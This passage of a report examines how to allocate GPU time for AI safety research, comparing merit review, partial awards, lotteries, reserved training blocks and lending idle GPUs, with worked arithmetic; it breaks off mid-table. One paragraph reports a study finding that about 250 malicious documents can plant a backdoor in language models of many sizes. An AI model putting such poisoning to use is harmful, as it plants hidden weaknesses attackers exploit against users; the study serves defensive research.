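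Michael and Middelkoop give examples of good and bad requests. The good request listed four tasks, the number of training runs for each and the measured compute per run. The bad one asked for 18,000 node-hours on nodes with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. It cited earlier experiments that had used about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours, but the applicants never explained how they got from those figures to the total. Almost any careful reader could find this problem, and reviewers who catch errors like it can save a lot of GPU time without judging which research is more important.

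Allen and Taufer report that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, which is now working out how a permanent version will run.

### Grants that include computing

Safety researchers can also apply for money and computing in a single proposal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads an international fund for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get credits for cloud computing and for using companies' AI models.

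The review had two stages. According to the government's grant listing, also called *The Alignment Project*, short expressions of interest were due on 10 September 2025 and the institute planned to choose a shortlist within a week. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from an assigned research sponsor. They were to hear the result between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline.

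For a safety researcher, this has advantages over AIRR. The reviewers want safety research, the author of a weak idea loses only the time spent on a short form, and nobody has to win a grant and then persuade a second committee to provide the GPUs. Cloud credits also avoid the queue on a shared cluster. The drawback is that the offer is not always available. Applications are closed, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

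### Partial awards in Canada

Canada holds an annual competition for resources on its national clusters, which serve all fields of research. Successful applicants usually get only part of what they asked for. The clusters count GPU time in a unit that gives faster GPUs more weight. In 2025, researchers submitted 702 applications for GPUs and other resources. They requested 43,862 unit-years of GPU time, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada awarded 13,673, or 31 per cent. In 2024, it awarded 21 per cent of the GPU time requested.

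More than 100 academics score the science in proposals to the Alliance. Separately, technical staff check whether the program runs efficiently and whether the amount requested is reasonable. The Alliance sets each GPU award according to the overall score, the technical case, the group's past use and size, and the field of research. It awarded 70 per cent of its GPU capacity this way. Anyone with an account can also run jobs on the national clusters without an award, at lower priority.

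Partial awards make reviewers' mistakes less serious, because a good project that gets an unlucky score may receive less time instead of nothing. This works well for an evaluation project that can test fewer models, but badly for training from scratch. At the average rate of 31 per cent, the 64-GPU team would receive about 6,700 GPU-hours, which is less than a third of the time needed to train one model.

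The system also gives applicants a reason to exaggerate. Someone who expects to get a third of what they request may ask for three times what they need. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that applicants mostly request more GPU time than they need and then underuse it, though it attributes this to the difficulty of estimating. It advises them to start using GPUs before they apply, much as UKRI does.

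### Can reviewers tell good projects from very good ones?

Merit review depends on reviewers who can rank proposals with some consistency. UKRI does not appear to have published results from the AIRR trial, so the best evidence comes from reviews of proposals for research grants and telescope time.

The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports on an earlier UKRI trial of distributed peer review. The unit, a government team that studies how science funding works, measured agreement between reviewers on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal and 0.7 with nine.

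A standard formula in statistics shows what this implies for other numbers of reviewers. If r is the agreement between two single reviewers, the agreement between the average scores of two separate sets of k reviewers is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The result for three reviewers implies that r is about 0.18. The formula then predicts 0.67 for nine reviewers, close to the published 0.7. For five reviewers, roughly the number an AIRR proposal is likely to get, it predicts 0.53.

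These numbers are easier to judge in terms of which proposals win. The table shows the share of winning proposals that would win again if new reviewers read the same proposals. It assumes that average scores follow a bell curve and that the top fifth of proposals win.

| Reviewers per proposal | Agreement | Winners who would win again | Reviews needed for 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 38% | 300 |
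| 5 | 0.53 | 45% | 500 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 56% | 900 |

If a pure lottery were rerun, 20 per cent of the winners would win again. With five reviewers, a much larger share would win again, but still less than half. AIRR may do worse than this because its proposals range from medicine to quantum technology, and the Innovator rules did not match reviewers to proposals by expertise.

A trial of distributed peer review at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, gave a more pessimistic result. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated the trial in *Applicants as Reviewers*. Stafford, a member of the team, explains in *Distributed Peer Review* that a second run would very probably have picked different winners, and that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking, or even a stable top ten. The formula above implies that enough reviewers would settle the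 order, so the two trials are hard to reconcile. The difference matters little to an operator, because nobody can find dozens of reviewers for each proposal.

Stafford suspects that reviewers disagree because they apply different standards. One cares most about methods, another about impact and a third about what could go wrong, but each has to give a single overall score. If he is right, clearer instructions might help more than adding reviewers.

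Appointed panels do not seem to be much better. Stafford cites research with the Dutch research council in which two panels that read the same proposals agreed only slightly more than by chance. Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* describes a study in which 167 applicants for telescope time each judged eight proposals that were also going through the usual review. The applicants agreed with one another about as much as members of ordinary committees do. The problem therefore seems to lie in ranking proposals, whoever does it.

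The evidence on cheating is more reassuring. Stafford's team found no sign that applicants in the Volkswagen trial marked down their rivals, although the design allowed it.

These findings weaken the case for fine rankings, but a coarser review may still be useful. Stafford suggests that reviewers might agree more readily on which projects cannot work, perhaps the bottom tenth. GPU requests seem well suited to this kind of review because a reviewer can check whether the arithmetic is correct, whether the model fits in the GPUs' memory and whether the team has run the program before.

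Reviewers on a safety cluster would have more in common than AIRR's reviewers do. Stafford thinks distributed review is most likely to work when applicants share a field or write for readers from several fields. But in a small field, the people who understand a proposal best are often the author's collaborators or competitors.

### Drawing lots among close proposals

If reviewers cannot reliably separate two proposals, drawing lots between them is at least honest, and it gives an unfashionable project near the cut-off the same chance as a fashionable one. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* reports that the Volkswagen Foundation used partial randomisation in an earlier programme for bold research ideas, which received over 5,000 applications for 183 grants. With fewer than 4% of applications succeeding, no panel could have ranked the leading candidates precisely.

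There is little evidence that lotteries improve results. The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials of partial randomisation and concluded that the evidence was too weak to call it a highly effective tool. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* objects that reviewers' scores also decide who gets into the draw. It is hard to explain why a gap of one mark should be meaningful if a gap of 0.2 marks is not.

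Lotteries suit GPU time better than they suit grants, because an operator can hold draws more often. A researcher who loses a draw for a fellowship may leave the field, but one who loses on the Gateway route can apply again in the next fortnightly round. With an even chance each time, they would need two attempts on average. Losing in a large annual call does much more harm, because the next chance is a year away.

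### What review costs

Review takes time from the people who run clusters as well as from researchers. For *FAIR-Compute* (2026), Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues interviewed seven British organisations, including cluster operators and government departments, between February and June 2026. The operators described allocation reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours. It is unclear whether this covers a single application or a whole round, which makes a large difference to the workload. The interviews were about general research computing and included no cluster devoted to safety.

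Two of the services had allocation cycles of several months, in which a team opened a call, technical staff checked the requests, a committee decided and decision letters went out. One of them, DiRAC, provides computing for theoretical physics and astronomy and assesses about 67 applications a round. It judges the scientific merit and the computing request independently, so a project can fail on either. Zachariadis and colleagues concluded that manual review, more than a lack of hardware, stopped these services from growing.

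A delay of several months is especially bad for safety research on current models. By the time a researcher gets approval to study a worrying behaviour they found in a new model, the developer may have replaced that model.

Applying is also harder for some researchers than for others. Allen and Taufer argue that it is hardest for those with heavy teaching loads and little administrative support. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users on the national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Differences in demand could explain part of this. Safety researchers with no institution are in a still weaker position, because AIRR requires the project lead to have a contract or a similar tie with an organisation.

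If the imaginary cluster of 80 GPUs ran only small projects, it could fit about 134 into each fortnight. Giving each project five one-hour reviews would take 670 hours, enough to keep more than eight people busy full time. Five reviews of the 64-GPU proposal would take five hours, or twenty if each reviewer spent half a day on it. Full review therefore takes very little time relative to the size of a large award, but far too much for a small one.

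### Light routes for small projects

Supporters of merit review can reply that not every proposal needs the same review. Programme staff can approve small requests against a few simple criteria, as they do on the Gateway route and for NAIRR's start-up awards, and send only large ones to reviewers. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a rapid route like this for small, exploratory and early-career projects. They estimate it would cost about £30,000 a year and take a third of one person's time.

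Setting a minimum request size for full review also helps, though perhaps not for long. Canada raised its minimum for the competition in 2024, mainly to reduce the number of applications, which fell from 707 to 670 that year and rose to 702 the next.

Distributed review saves time for larger projects too. The UK Metascience Unit found that its trial took about three months less and was 53 to 65 per cent faster than typical UKRI calls. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that the Volkswagen trial cut the time by over 50 per cent. Projects in the 2026 AIRR call could start 38 days after it closed. For comparison, UKRI's targeted funding calls took a median of 127 days in 2025–26, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*.

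These savings go mainly to the funder. Distributed review moves the reading from recruited experts to the applicants, and a call with 100 applicants still needs up to 500 reviews. Some of the applicants who do this work will get no GPU time. In the UKRI trial, 84 per cent of applicants surveyed said the process had expanded their knowledge of the field, which suggests that most accepted this arrangement.

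Partial randomisation saves less work than its supporters sometimes suggest. On AIRR's larger routes, UKRI draws lots only after reviewers have read and scored every proposal, so the draw replaces only the final discussion of close cases. To save more, an operator would have to ask reviewers only to pass or fail each proposal, then draw lots among those that passed. The evidence on reviewer agreement gives this approach some support, at least for mid-sized projects.

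UKRI is generally moving towards lighter review. From October 2026, it is using distributed review for more of its popular calls and testing whether its own staff can reject weak applications at the start. It is also planning to compare an AI system's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. If AI tools make proposals much quicker to write, operators that still rely on a fixed pool of human reviewers will probably struggle most.

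An award does not determine when a job runs. AIRR projects have usage quotas to keep access predictable for everyone, and UKRI can pause a project to make room for urgent national work. On the imaginary cluster, the 64-GPU team could win its full award and still have to wait for eight empty nodes.

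## The case for reserving blocks for large training runs

Supporters of reserved blocks argue that some valuable safety experiments will never run on a busy cluster if teams have to wait for enough nodes to empty by chance. For a team that needs 64 GPUs, the operator would choose a start date, stop long jobs from starting on eight nodes beforehand, and give the team all eight nodes on that date.

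### Why large runs get stuck

Training a model from scratch is a long series of steps, each starting from the model the previous step produced. In the method Tice and colleagues used, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on its own portion of the text. The GPUs combine their results before the next step begins, so if one fails, the others have to stop. A training run can't be split into independent tasks like the audit study's 1,920, which could run on whichever GPUs were free.

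It could use fewer GPUs for longer. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were small enough to fit on a single H100, so eight GPUs could have trained one. But on eight GPUs, four consecutive runs the size of the imaginary one would take about 15 months. Tice and colleagues had a cluster of 256 GPUs, on which 20,000 GPU-hours takes a little over three days.

An ordinary queue rarely frees 64 GPUs at once. Suppose the imaginary cluster's 80 GPUs are all running single-GPU jobs that last eight hours each. One GPU comes free every six minutes on average, and if the scheduler always gives it to the next small job, the large run never starts. A scheduler with backfill does hold GPUs for the job at the front of the queue, but the team can't be sure when its run will reach the front or whether it will stay there. The cluster's usual time limit would also stop the run after a few days. A reservation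 gives the run a fixed start date and can exempt it from the time limit.

Large runs may also need nodes that are close together, because their GPUs exchange a lot of data. Empire AI's guide *GB200 NVL72 SuperPOD* describes a machine with 288 GPUs in four racks, on which users can request nodes in groups. Larger groups suit jobs that communicate heavily, but jobs that request them can take longer to start.

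### What only a full run can show

Reserving a block makes sense only if a cheaper experiment can't answer the same question. The results from *Alignment Pretraining* point both ways.

Showing a model documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout a full training run worked only slightly better than adding them at the end, in an extra billion tokens (fragments of text). After the usual finishing stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, the first model chose the misaligned answer 13.2 per cent of the time and the second 15.2 per cent. The main training used 550 billion tokens, so if GPU time rises in proportion to the amount of text, the extra stage took about 40 GPU-hours, which an ordinary queue could easily handle.

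Documents about badly behaved AI systems gave a very different pattern. Adding them only late in training raised the finished model's rate of misaligned answers from 35 per cent to about 45, while adding them throughout lowered it to 27 per cent. A team with only enough GPU time for late-stage training would have reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of including such text from the start. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance, but an experiment limited to late-stage training would not have shown it.

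The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes another safety study on Isambard-AI that trained models from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute investigated how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can later exploit. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although most people had expected larger models to need proportionally more. The team could find this out only by training models of different sizes.

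Even so, the demand for full runs may be falling. Geodesic Research, the non-profit that ran *Alignment Pretraining*, is moving away from them. It found that later training could serve its purpose and let it work with larger, more capable open models. Large AI companies had also told it that they could adopt changes to later training more easily. It now mostly uses a model with 120 billion parameters, whose weights alone would fill three 80 GB GPUs at 16 bits per parameter. Training needs several times as much memory. Safety groups like Geodesic will probably still need many GPUs at once, but for days rather than weeks.

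A project that uses many GPU-hours doesn't necessarily need a reserved block. One finance project on Isambard-AI used 50,000 GPU-hours to build more than 600 models, or about 80 GPU-hours per model. An ordinary queue could handle those jobs, because no single model needs a large part of the cluster.

### What it costs to empty the nodes

An administrator creates a Slurm reservation by specifying the nodes, start time, length and permitted users. The scheduler then won't start a job on those nodes if its walltime would run past the start of the reservation. Jobs already running finish as normal, and their GPUs become idle one by one.

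Suppose no job on the imaginary cluster may run for more than 48 hours, and the operator reserves 64 GPUs 48 hours before the training run starts. If the running jobs finish at an even rate over that time, each GPU sits idle for 24 hours on average. That wastes 64 × 24 = 1,536 GPU-hours, or about 7 per cent of the 21,504 that the run will use.

More generally, if T is the longest time a job may run and D is the length of the block, the idle time as a share of the block is:

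idle share = T / (2D)

The number of GPUs cancels out. What matters is how long other people's jobs can last compared with the block.

| Longest job allowed | Idle GPU-hours for 64 GPUs | Share of a 14-day block | Share of a 3-day block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 384 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 days | 1,536 | 7% | 33% |
| 7 days | 5,376 | 25% | 117% |

Reserving a three-day block on a cluster with seven-day jobs would waste more GPU time than the project used. If safety groups move towards shorter runs, operators will need shorter time limits to keep this waste down. Scheduling large runs back to back also helps, because the cluster has to be emptied only once. For two 14-day runs, this halves the waste to under 4 per cent.

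Backfill can recover most of the rest. If plenty of four-hour, single-GPU jobs are waiting, the scheduler can keep starting them until less than four hours remain. Each GPU then sits idle for about two hours, for a total of 128 GPU-hours, or 0.6 per cent of the run. Backfill works only if users request realistic times.

### How Harvard's Kempner Institute decides

The Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre that studies natural and artificial intelligence, has some of the most detailed published rules for reservations. Its cluster serves AI and neuroscience research in general, with a specific focus on large projects "across hundreds of GPUs", according to guidelines approved in June 2024. In 2026 the institute listed 528 A100s and H100s.

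Most users can't get hundreds of GPUs in the ordinary queue. The Kempner Institute's *Cluster Usage Policies* limit each user to 16 GPUs at once, each lab to 96 and each job to two days. The institute asks people who need more to try the preemptible queue first, where these caps don't apply but the scheduler can interrupt a job. Outside that queue, it asks them to submit large jobs only when there is a lot of spare capacity, and to check every hour that others still have room. It also suggests setting a time limit and using fewer GPUs for longer. If none of this works, the user can request a reservation.

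The Cluster Committee evaluates each request. The project must be new and limited in time, and it must either closely fit the institute's mission or respond to one of the institute's calls for proposals. It must also need more computing than the team could freely get elsewhere at Harvard. The committee can approve a request but change the dates, the length or the number of GPUs, and its decision is final. A team that uses its block for anything other than the approved project can lose the reservation and its access to the cluster.

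The institute may also pause a reservation, or schedule it outside the two weeks before a major conference deadline. This protects smaller projects when they most need GPUs, but a large run then has to save checkpoints often enough to resume after a pause.

Harvard faculty outside the Kempner Institute can apply separately for its Accelerator Awards, which offer up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours. That would be enough to train both models in a comparison on the imaginary cluster's scale, with two days to spare. Applicants must already have tested their code on at least a quarter of the GPUs they request. They also submit a timeline showing how many GPUs each phase needs, so a project doesn't have to hold all 64 from the first day. In 2026, applications closed on 15 May and the institute planned to announce awards on 10 June, with most projects starting within the following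 90 days.

These rules seem well suited to a safety cluster, especially the requirement to first try options that use less compute. They are not evidence that reserved blocks produce better research, and the institute does not appear to have published figures on how fully teams use the blocks.

### Empire AI's priority weeks

From December 2024 to August 2025, Empire AI Alpha, the shared cluster in New York State, rotated priority on part of the cluster among six institutions, one each week. Harrison writes in *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption* that the aim was to guarantee each institution its share and shorten the wait for large jobs while leaving few GPUs idle.

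Other institutions could still use the priority nodes. If a priority job needed one, the scheduler gave the job running there a few minutes, then stopped it and put it back in the queue. The scheduler therefore didn't have to empty nodes in advance, but users whose jobs were stopped lost any work done since their last checkpoint.

At first, 12 of the 13 nodes were in the priority group. Empire AI cut this to six, both to give everyone else more access and because most jobs used only one node. With eight GPUs per node, six nodes supply 8,064 GPU-hours a week. The hypothetical 64-GPU run would have had to shrink to 48 GPUs and would have needed nearly three priority weeks. Because those weeks came six weeks apart, training one model would have taken about three months if the team relied on them alone. The rotation gave institutions equal time, but in blocks too small for this kind of experiment.

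Empire AI ended the rotation on 1 September 2025 and moved every queue to fair share. According to Arias, each institution could later use at most 96 of Alpha's 192 GPUs at once. A 64-GPU run would take two-thirds of its university's maximum, so the team would have to persuade its own colleagues as well as meet the scheduler's requirements.

The consortium also charges more for priority. Under the system described in *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (Harrison, 2025), an hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit in the ordinary queue and two in the priority queue. Harrison estimates that an average project will get about 20,000 units a year. That wouldn't cover even one 64-GPU run, which would use 21,504 units at the ordinary rate and 43,008 with priority. Charging more for priority discourages people from claiming urgency they don't have, but somebody still has to award large projects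 enough units to cover it.

Empire AI now separates jobs by size as well. The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* explains that jobs on the newer Beta system must request at least four GPUs, while Alpha sends single-GPU jobs to a separate set of nodes. These rules stop a few tiny jobs from blocking several large nodes without anyone having to approve a reservation, but they don't give a large run a start date.

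### Choosing projects that lack only computing

The British government's Sovereign AI Unit gave out large amounts of time on Isambard-AI through the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a call open from 30 June to 7 July 2025. Applicants answered 17 questions, and an expert panel was to judge the applications quickly. Projects had to be highly ambitious or offer a significant opportunity that would be impossible without Isambard-AI. Applicants also had to show that a lack of computing power, rather than a lack of expertise, was limiting their progress.

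That last test makes sense for reserved blocks, because extra GPUs help a team with a working program and nowhere to run it far more than a team that doesn't know how to train across many nodes. But the unit also asked for previous use of GPUs in frontier AI research, which favours people who already have access to large clusters. A safety researcher who had a good idea but only four GPUs would have had trouble qualifying.

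The call was also limited to universities and public research organisations, so an independent safety non-profit couldn't apply by itself. The call's priority areas were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security, so safety projects would have had to fit under one of those.

Eligibility for this time has since changed. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by Sovereign AI* invites applications from "high-potential UK startups". One company, Prima Mente, received a million GPU-hours through the Sovereign AI Fund to train models for diagnosing dementia, enough for 46 of the hypothetical 64-GPU runs. The University of Bristol reports that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed.

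### Did reservations raise GPU use at the National Research Platform?

The National Research Platform (NRP) combines more than 1,400 GPUs of many types at over 70 sites, most of them in the United States. Weitzel, Graves and colleagues (2025) report in *The National Research Platform* that average GPU utilisation across the NRP rose from 21.49 to 31.37 per cent, a relative increase of 46 per cent, after it introduced a reservation system for A100s. They credit the system for the increase.

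The National Research Platform's *Reservations* explains that many A100s were running jobs that didn't need such a powerful chip. The platform limited every group's use of A100s and offered to adjust the limit for groups whose work required them. Despite its name, this system did not set aside blocks for large runs, so the result is mainly about matching jobs to the right chips.

It is also hard to tell how much of the increase the system caused, because Weitzel and colleagues compared the platform before and after the change without a control group. Utilisation was higher afterwards, so the comparison gives no sign that the limits left the platform emptier. But demand grew over the same period, which would have kept the GPUs busier under any rules. New hardware or different users could also have changed the average.

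The size of the increase is another reason for caution. The average covers all the platform's GPUs, while the limits applied only to A100s. If A100s made up a tenth of the total, taking them from idle to fully used would add 10 percentage points, barely more than the 9.9 reported. Unless A100s were a much larger share, other GPUs must have become busier too. Some may have run jobs that the limits kept off the A100s, but others may have had more users.

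A better test would compare A100s over the same months with a similar type of GPU that had no limits. The platform could also switch the limits on and off in alternate months and check whether utilisation changed with them.

### Who waits and who gets the blocks

The obvious objection to a large block is that small projects have to wait. On the imaginary cluster, the 64-GPU run leaves them only 16 GPUs for two weeks. One such run in three months takes about 12 per cent of the cluster's GPU time, which is easier to justify. An operator can limit how often blocks occur and announce them early so that people with deadlines can plan around them. On a real cluster, the operator would need job records to find out who actually waits.

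Using 32 GPUs for 28 days would take the same number of GPU-hours and leave 48 GPUs for everyone else. It would also halve the GPU-hours lost while emptying the nodes, to 768. The team would wait twice as long for its result, which seems a fair tradeoff for many safety questions, though probably not for a study of a model that its developer is about to replace.

Reserved blocks can also end up with insiders. At the Kempner Institute, 70 per cent of the ordinary fair share goes to its directors, its investigators and associate faculty who have helped pay for the cluster. Contributions start at $300,000 and increase a lab's fair share, but they do not bring priority access, so a donor who wants dedicated GPUs has to request a reservation like anyone else. On the NRP, by contrast, groups that supplied A100s have unrestricted access to A100s, and those that supplied hardware can reserve their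 own nodes.

The Accelerator Awards take a more direct approach by excluding the institute's own investigators and associate faculty. A safety cluster could set aside some of its blocks for new groups in the same way. It could also publish who holds each block and when it ends, as Colorado State University's *Saidie Cluster* does for the engineering school's AI cluster. Committee members in this field are likely to know many of the applicants, and publishing these details would make favouritism easier to spot.

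### When a large run fails

A failed small project wastes 200 GPU-hours, but if the 64-GPU team discovers at the end that it prepared its training data wrongly, it has wasted 80 per cent of the cluster's GPU time for the fortnight.

Hardware faults are less serious if the team saves checkpoints. With a checkpoint every two hours, a fault wipes out about an hour's work on average, or 64 GPU-hours, plus the time to restart. The block still needs spare time. Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal for a safety study, adds 15 per cent to its computing budget for restarts, tuning and failed runs. The same margin would add about two days to the 64-GPU run.

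A pilot run can catch many mistakes before the block begins. The same proposal budgets 1,700 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H200s to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters twice, or about 850 each time. Ignoring differences between chips, one such pilot would use 4 per cent as much GPU time as the large run. Pilots would save as much GPU time as they use if they prevented one wasted large run in every 25. A small pilot won't reveal problems that appear only when a program runs across many nodes, so the Kempner Institute's test on a quarter of the requested GPUs is a useful addition. UKRI's small first awards on AIRR serve a similar purpose.

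The operator can also release the block in stages. It could give the team 64 GPUs for three days, then check that training is running at the expected speed and that the model is improving as the pilot did. If either check fails, the remaining 11 days, or 16,896 GPU-hours, go back to the queue. This should catch technical failures, but it can't show whether the finished model will answer the research question. The operator shouldn't stop a run just because early results look disappointing, since a well-run experiment that finds no effect is still useful.

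A team that isn't ready on time can waste as much GPU time as emptying the nodes. Leaving 64 GPUs unused for one day wastes another 1,536 GPU-hours. Slurm can cancel a reservation once it has been idle for a set time. A less drastic option is to let preemptible jobs use the block until the team's first job arrives, much as Empire AI did with its priority nodes.

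## The case for lending out idle GPUs

Clusters lose GPU time in several ways, including when nobody has started using a reserved block. Supporters of lending would put idle GPUs to use before debating how large each project's share should be. When a cluster is full, extra GPU-hours for one project have to come from another, but idle hours can be lent without taking any from the other projects. Idle hours also can't be saved for later.

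On the imaginary cluster of 80 GPUs, raising occupancy from 60 to 80 per cent would use another 5,376 GPU-hours every fortnight. That is as much as two new nodes would supply, and enough for about 27 small projects. No committee has to decide which projects deserve the time. But the usual owners will want their GPUs back, sometimes at short notice.

### When researchers want GPUs

Lending works only if some groups have idle GPUs while others need more. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed submission dates, so their demand tends to peak at the same time. One speaker in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* said that sharing is hard around these deadlines and that researchers would ideally get much more computing then.

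There is little evidence on the size of these peaks. *A Green(er) World for A.I* (Zhao, Frey and colleagues, 2023) compared the number of conference deadlines in each month of 2020 and 2021 with the monthly power use of MIT's SuperCloud, a cluster for AI and other research. Power use rose sharply from early 2021, ahead of a run of deadlines, and went well above its level a year earlier, although temperatures were similar.

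This evidence is suggestive at most. Power use is a rough stand-in for demand, and on SuperCloud it also rises in summer, when the machines need more cooling. Spring 2020 is a poor baseline because campuses weren't operating normally. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it doesn't establish a definite link.

Newer records count jobs instead of electricity. In *Design and Operation of Shared Machine Learning Clusters on Campus*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 128 GPUs at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology from July 2021 to December 2023. Submissions jumped around January 2022, in late April and early May, and in late January 2023, "possibly" because of paper deadlines. They didn't test this explanation, and a jump in submissions may consist of many tiny jobs. Even in one busy week, demand for GPUs exceeded the cluster's capacity only about 30 per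 cent of the time.

Demand can be much steadier in other fields. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) records several days of high demand at a French centre for nuclear and particle physics, but only a modest difference between office hours and the rest of the day. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) reports that some A100s and older V100s on the French national supercomputer Jean Zay were less busy at weekends. The H100s averaged over 90 per cent occupancy, so a lending scheme there would have had few of the best chips to offer.

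Several operators plan around deadlines. TU Delft's *Policies & Usage guidelines* let a group have nodes reserved for a limited time before a deadline. The University of California, Riverside normally limits each user to two GPUs, but UCR HPCC's *Queue Policies* list paper deadlines among the reasons for a temporary increase. Tübingen ML Cloud's *ML Cloud Conferences* lists 20 conference entries so that staff at the University of Tübingen's machine learning cluster can avoid regular maintenance near submission dates. Aalto Scientific Computing, however, won't free up GPUs for deadlines because the university bought its cluster for general use. These policies are evidence that operators expect deadline pressure, but not of how large it is.

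Full-paper deadlines on the Tübingen list fell in at least eight months of 2026. On a cluster that serves computer vision, robotics and language research, one group can often lend GPUs while another rushes to finish a paper. Safety researchers who all submit to the same two or three conferences would have much less to lend each other when they most need it.

### Idle quotas on a busy cluster

Demand also changes during the day, and fixed quotas stop a cluster from adapting. On the university cluster described in *DeepShare*, most jobs arrived between 10:00 and 12:00 or between 14:00 and 18:00. Groups that had reached their monthly quotas waited while other GPUs sat unused.

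Delays were especially bad for short jobs, which made up 62 per cent of submissions and used 11 per cent of GPU-hours. Their median running time was under 30 minutes, and their median wait was 47 minutes. Quotas caused only part of this delay, because the cluster also ran a first-come queue.

The cluster's average compute utilisation was 19.8 per cent, but fewer than four-fifths of its GPUs may have been free. If half of them had jobs and each job used 40 per cent of its GPU's capacity, the average would be 20 per cent. Lending could fill the idle half, but the jobs already running would still use only 40 per cent of their GPUs' capacity.

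Private ownership, like a quota, can leave GPUs idle. *ReclaimNet* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average utilisation below 35 per cent over two months on 54 nodes at a research university. The machines belonged to individual professors and labs, who lent them voluntarily and could take them back at any time.

### Preemptible queues and checkpoints

The simplest way to lend idle GPUs is a queue for jobs that can tolerate interruption. The University of Pittsburgh's Center for Research Computing describes one in *Preemptible Partitions*. Jobs in this queue run free of charge on idle GPUs, and the usual caps on a group's GPUs don't apply. When a regular job needs the GPUs, the scheduler, Slurm, gives the borrower 30 seconds' warning, then stops the borrower's job and puts it back in the queue. The job later starts again from the beginning unless the program has saved a checkpoint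 and can load it.

Harvard Medical School's *O2 GPU Re-Queue Partition* describes a partition that lends out GPUs bought by individual labs, including twelve A100s with 80 GB of memory. Labs may be more willing to put their own hardware into a shared cluster if they know they can get it back.

Suppose a job borrows eight GPUs and saves its state every two hours, so an interruption erases an hour of work on average. If restarting takes another 15 minutes, each interruption wastes 1.25 × 8 = 10 GPU-hours.

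| Average time between interruptions | GPU-hours borrowed | GPU-hours lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 192 | 10 | 95% |
| 12 hours | 96 | 10 | 90% |
| 6 hours | 48 | 10 | 79% |
| 3 hours | 24 | 10 | 58% |

Even the case in the last row is a gain for the cluster if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, but the borrower might prefer waiting in the ordinary queue to being stopped eight times a day.

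Saving more often reduces the loss, but the job makes no progress while it writes a checkpoint. A long-established formula, which Jia and colleagues adapt to lending, balances the two costs. If w is the time needed to write a checkpoint and T is the average time between interruptions, then:

best interval between checkpoints = √(2wT)

If a checkpoint takes three minutes to write and a job is interrupted every three hours, this gives an interval of √(2 × 0.05 × 3) = 0.55 hours, or about 33 minutes. Switching to that interval from two hours would cut the total time lost, including time spent writing checkpoints, from about 44 per cent to 27 per cent.

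The average can hide variation by time of day, though. On the campus that Jia and colleagues studied, 42 per cent of withdrawals came without notice, mostly around lunchtime and early evening. The risk was up to six times higher at these peaks than at quiet hours, so a program could save its progress often during the peaks and less often overnight.

Relying on the final warning is risky for large models. The checkpoints on that campus ranged from about 120 MB to 48 GB. Many of its links run at 1 gigabit per second, which lets a program send at most 3.75 GB in 30 seconds. That is enough for many small models, but the largest checkpoint would need more than six minutes.

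### Which safety work can use borrowed GPUs

Batches of evaluations suit borrowed GPU time well, because each test can run separately and a scheduler can repeat the ones it stopped. The audit tasks that Goyal and colleagues ran were short, so stopping one would rarely have lost much work. Pittsburgh lets a user have up to 1,000 preemptible jobs running or waiting at once, so all 1,920 tasks would have fitted into two batches. Parameter sweeps, which repeat an experiment with many settings, work in much the same way.

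Interactive work is poorly suited to borrowed GPUs. A researcher examining a model's internal workings may have loaded the model into memory and built up hours of partial results. Pittsburgh's scheduler can't put an interactive session back in the queue, so preemption ends it.

Long training runs across many nodes suit borrowed GPUs even less, because the owner of any one node can stop the whole run. Suppose owners reclaim each node once every 48 hours on average, at unrelated times. A job on one node that saves every two hours would lose about 3 per cent of its time. A 64-GPU run on eight nodes would be interrupted every six hours on average and lose about 21 per cent. After each interruption, it would also have to wait for another free node. The team could use borrowed GPUs for pilot runs and for testing the finished model, but it would still need a reserved block for the main run.

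Borrowing idle GPUs also takes skill. Aalto Scientific Computing keeps preemptible jobs optional because saving and resuming work at scale can be a big step for new users. It expects heavy users to learn to run them, which leaves more ordinary GPU time for everyone else. A small safety team may have no engineer to write the code for saving and resuming jobs, so cluster operators who want their idle GPUs used should probably provide a tested template.

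### Borrowing quotas with a right to reclaim them

A group is more likely to lend its quota if it can be sure of getting it back. Runway, which trains video-generation models, has published a system built on this guarantee. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) gives an example with three teams.

| Team | GPUs reserved | GPUs in use | GPUs available to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
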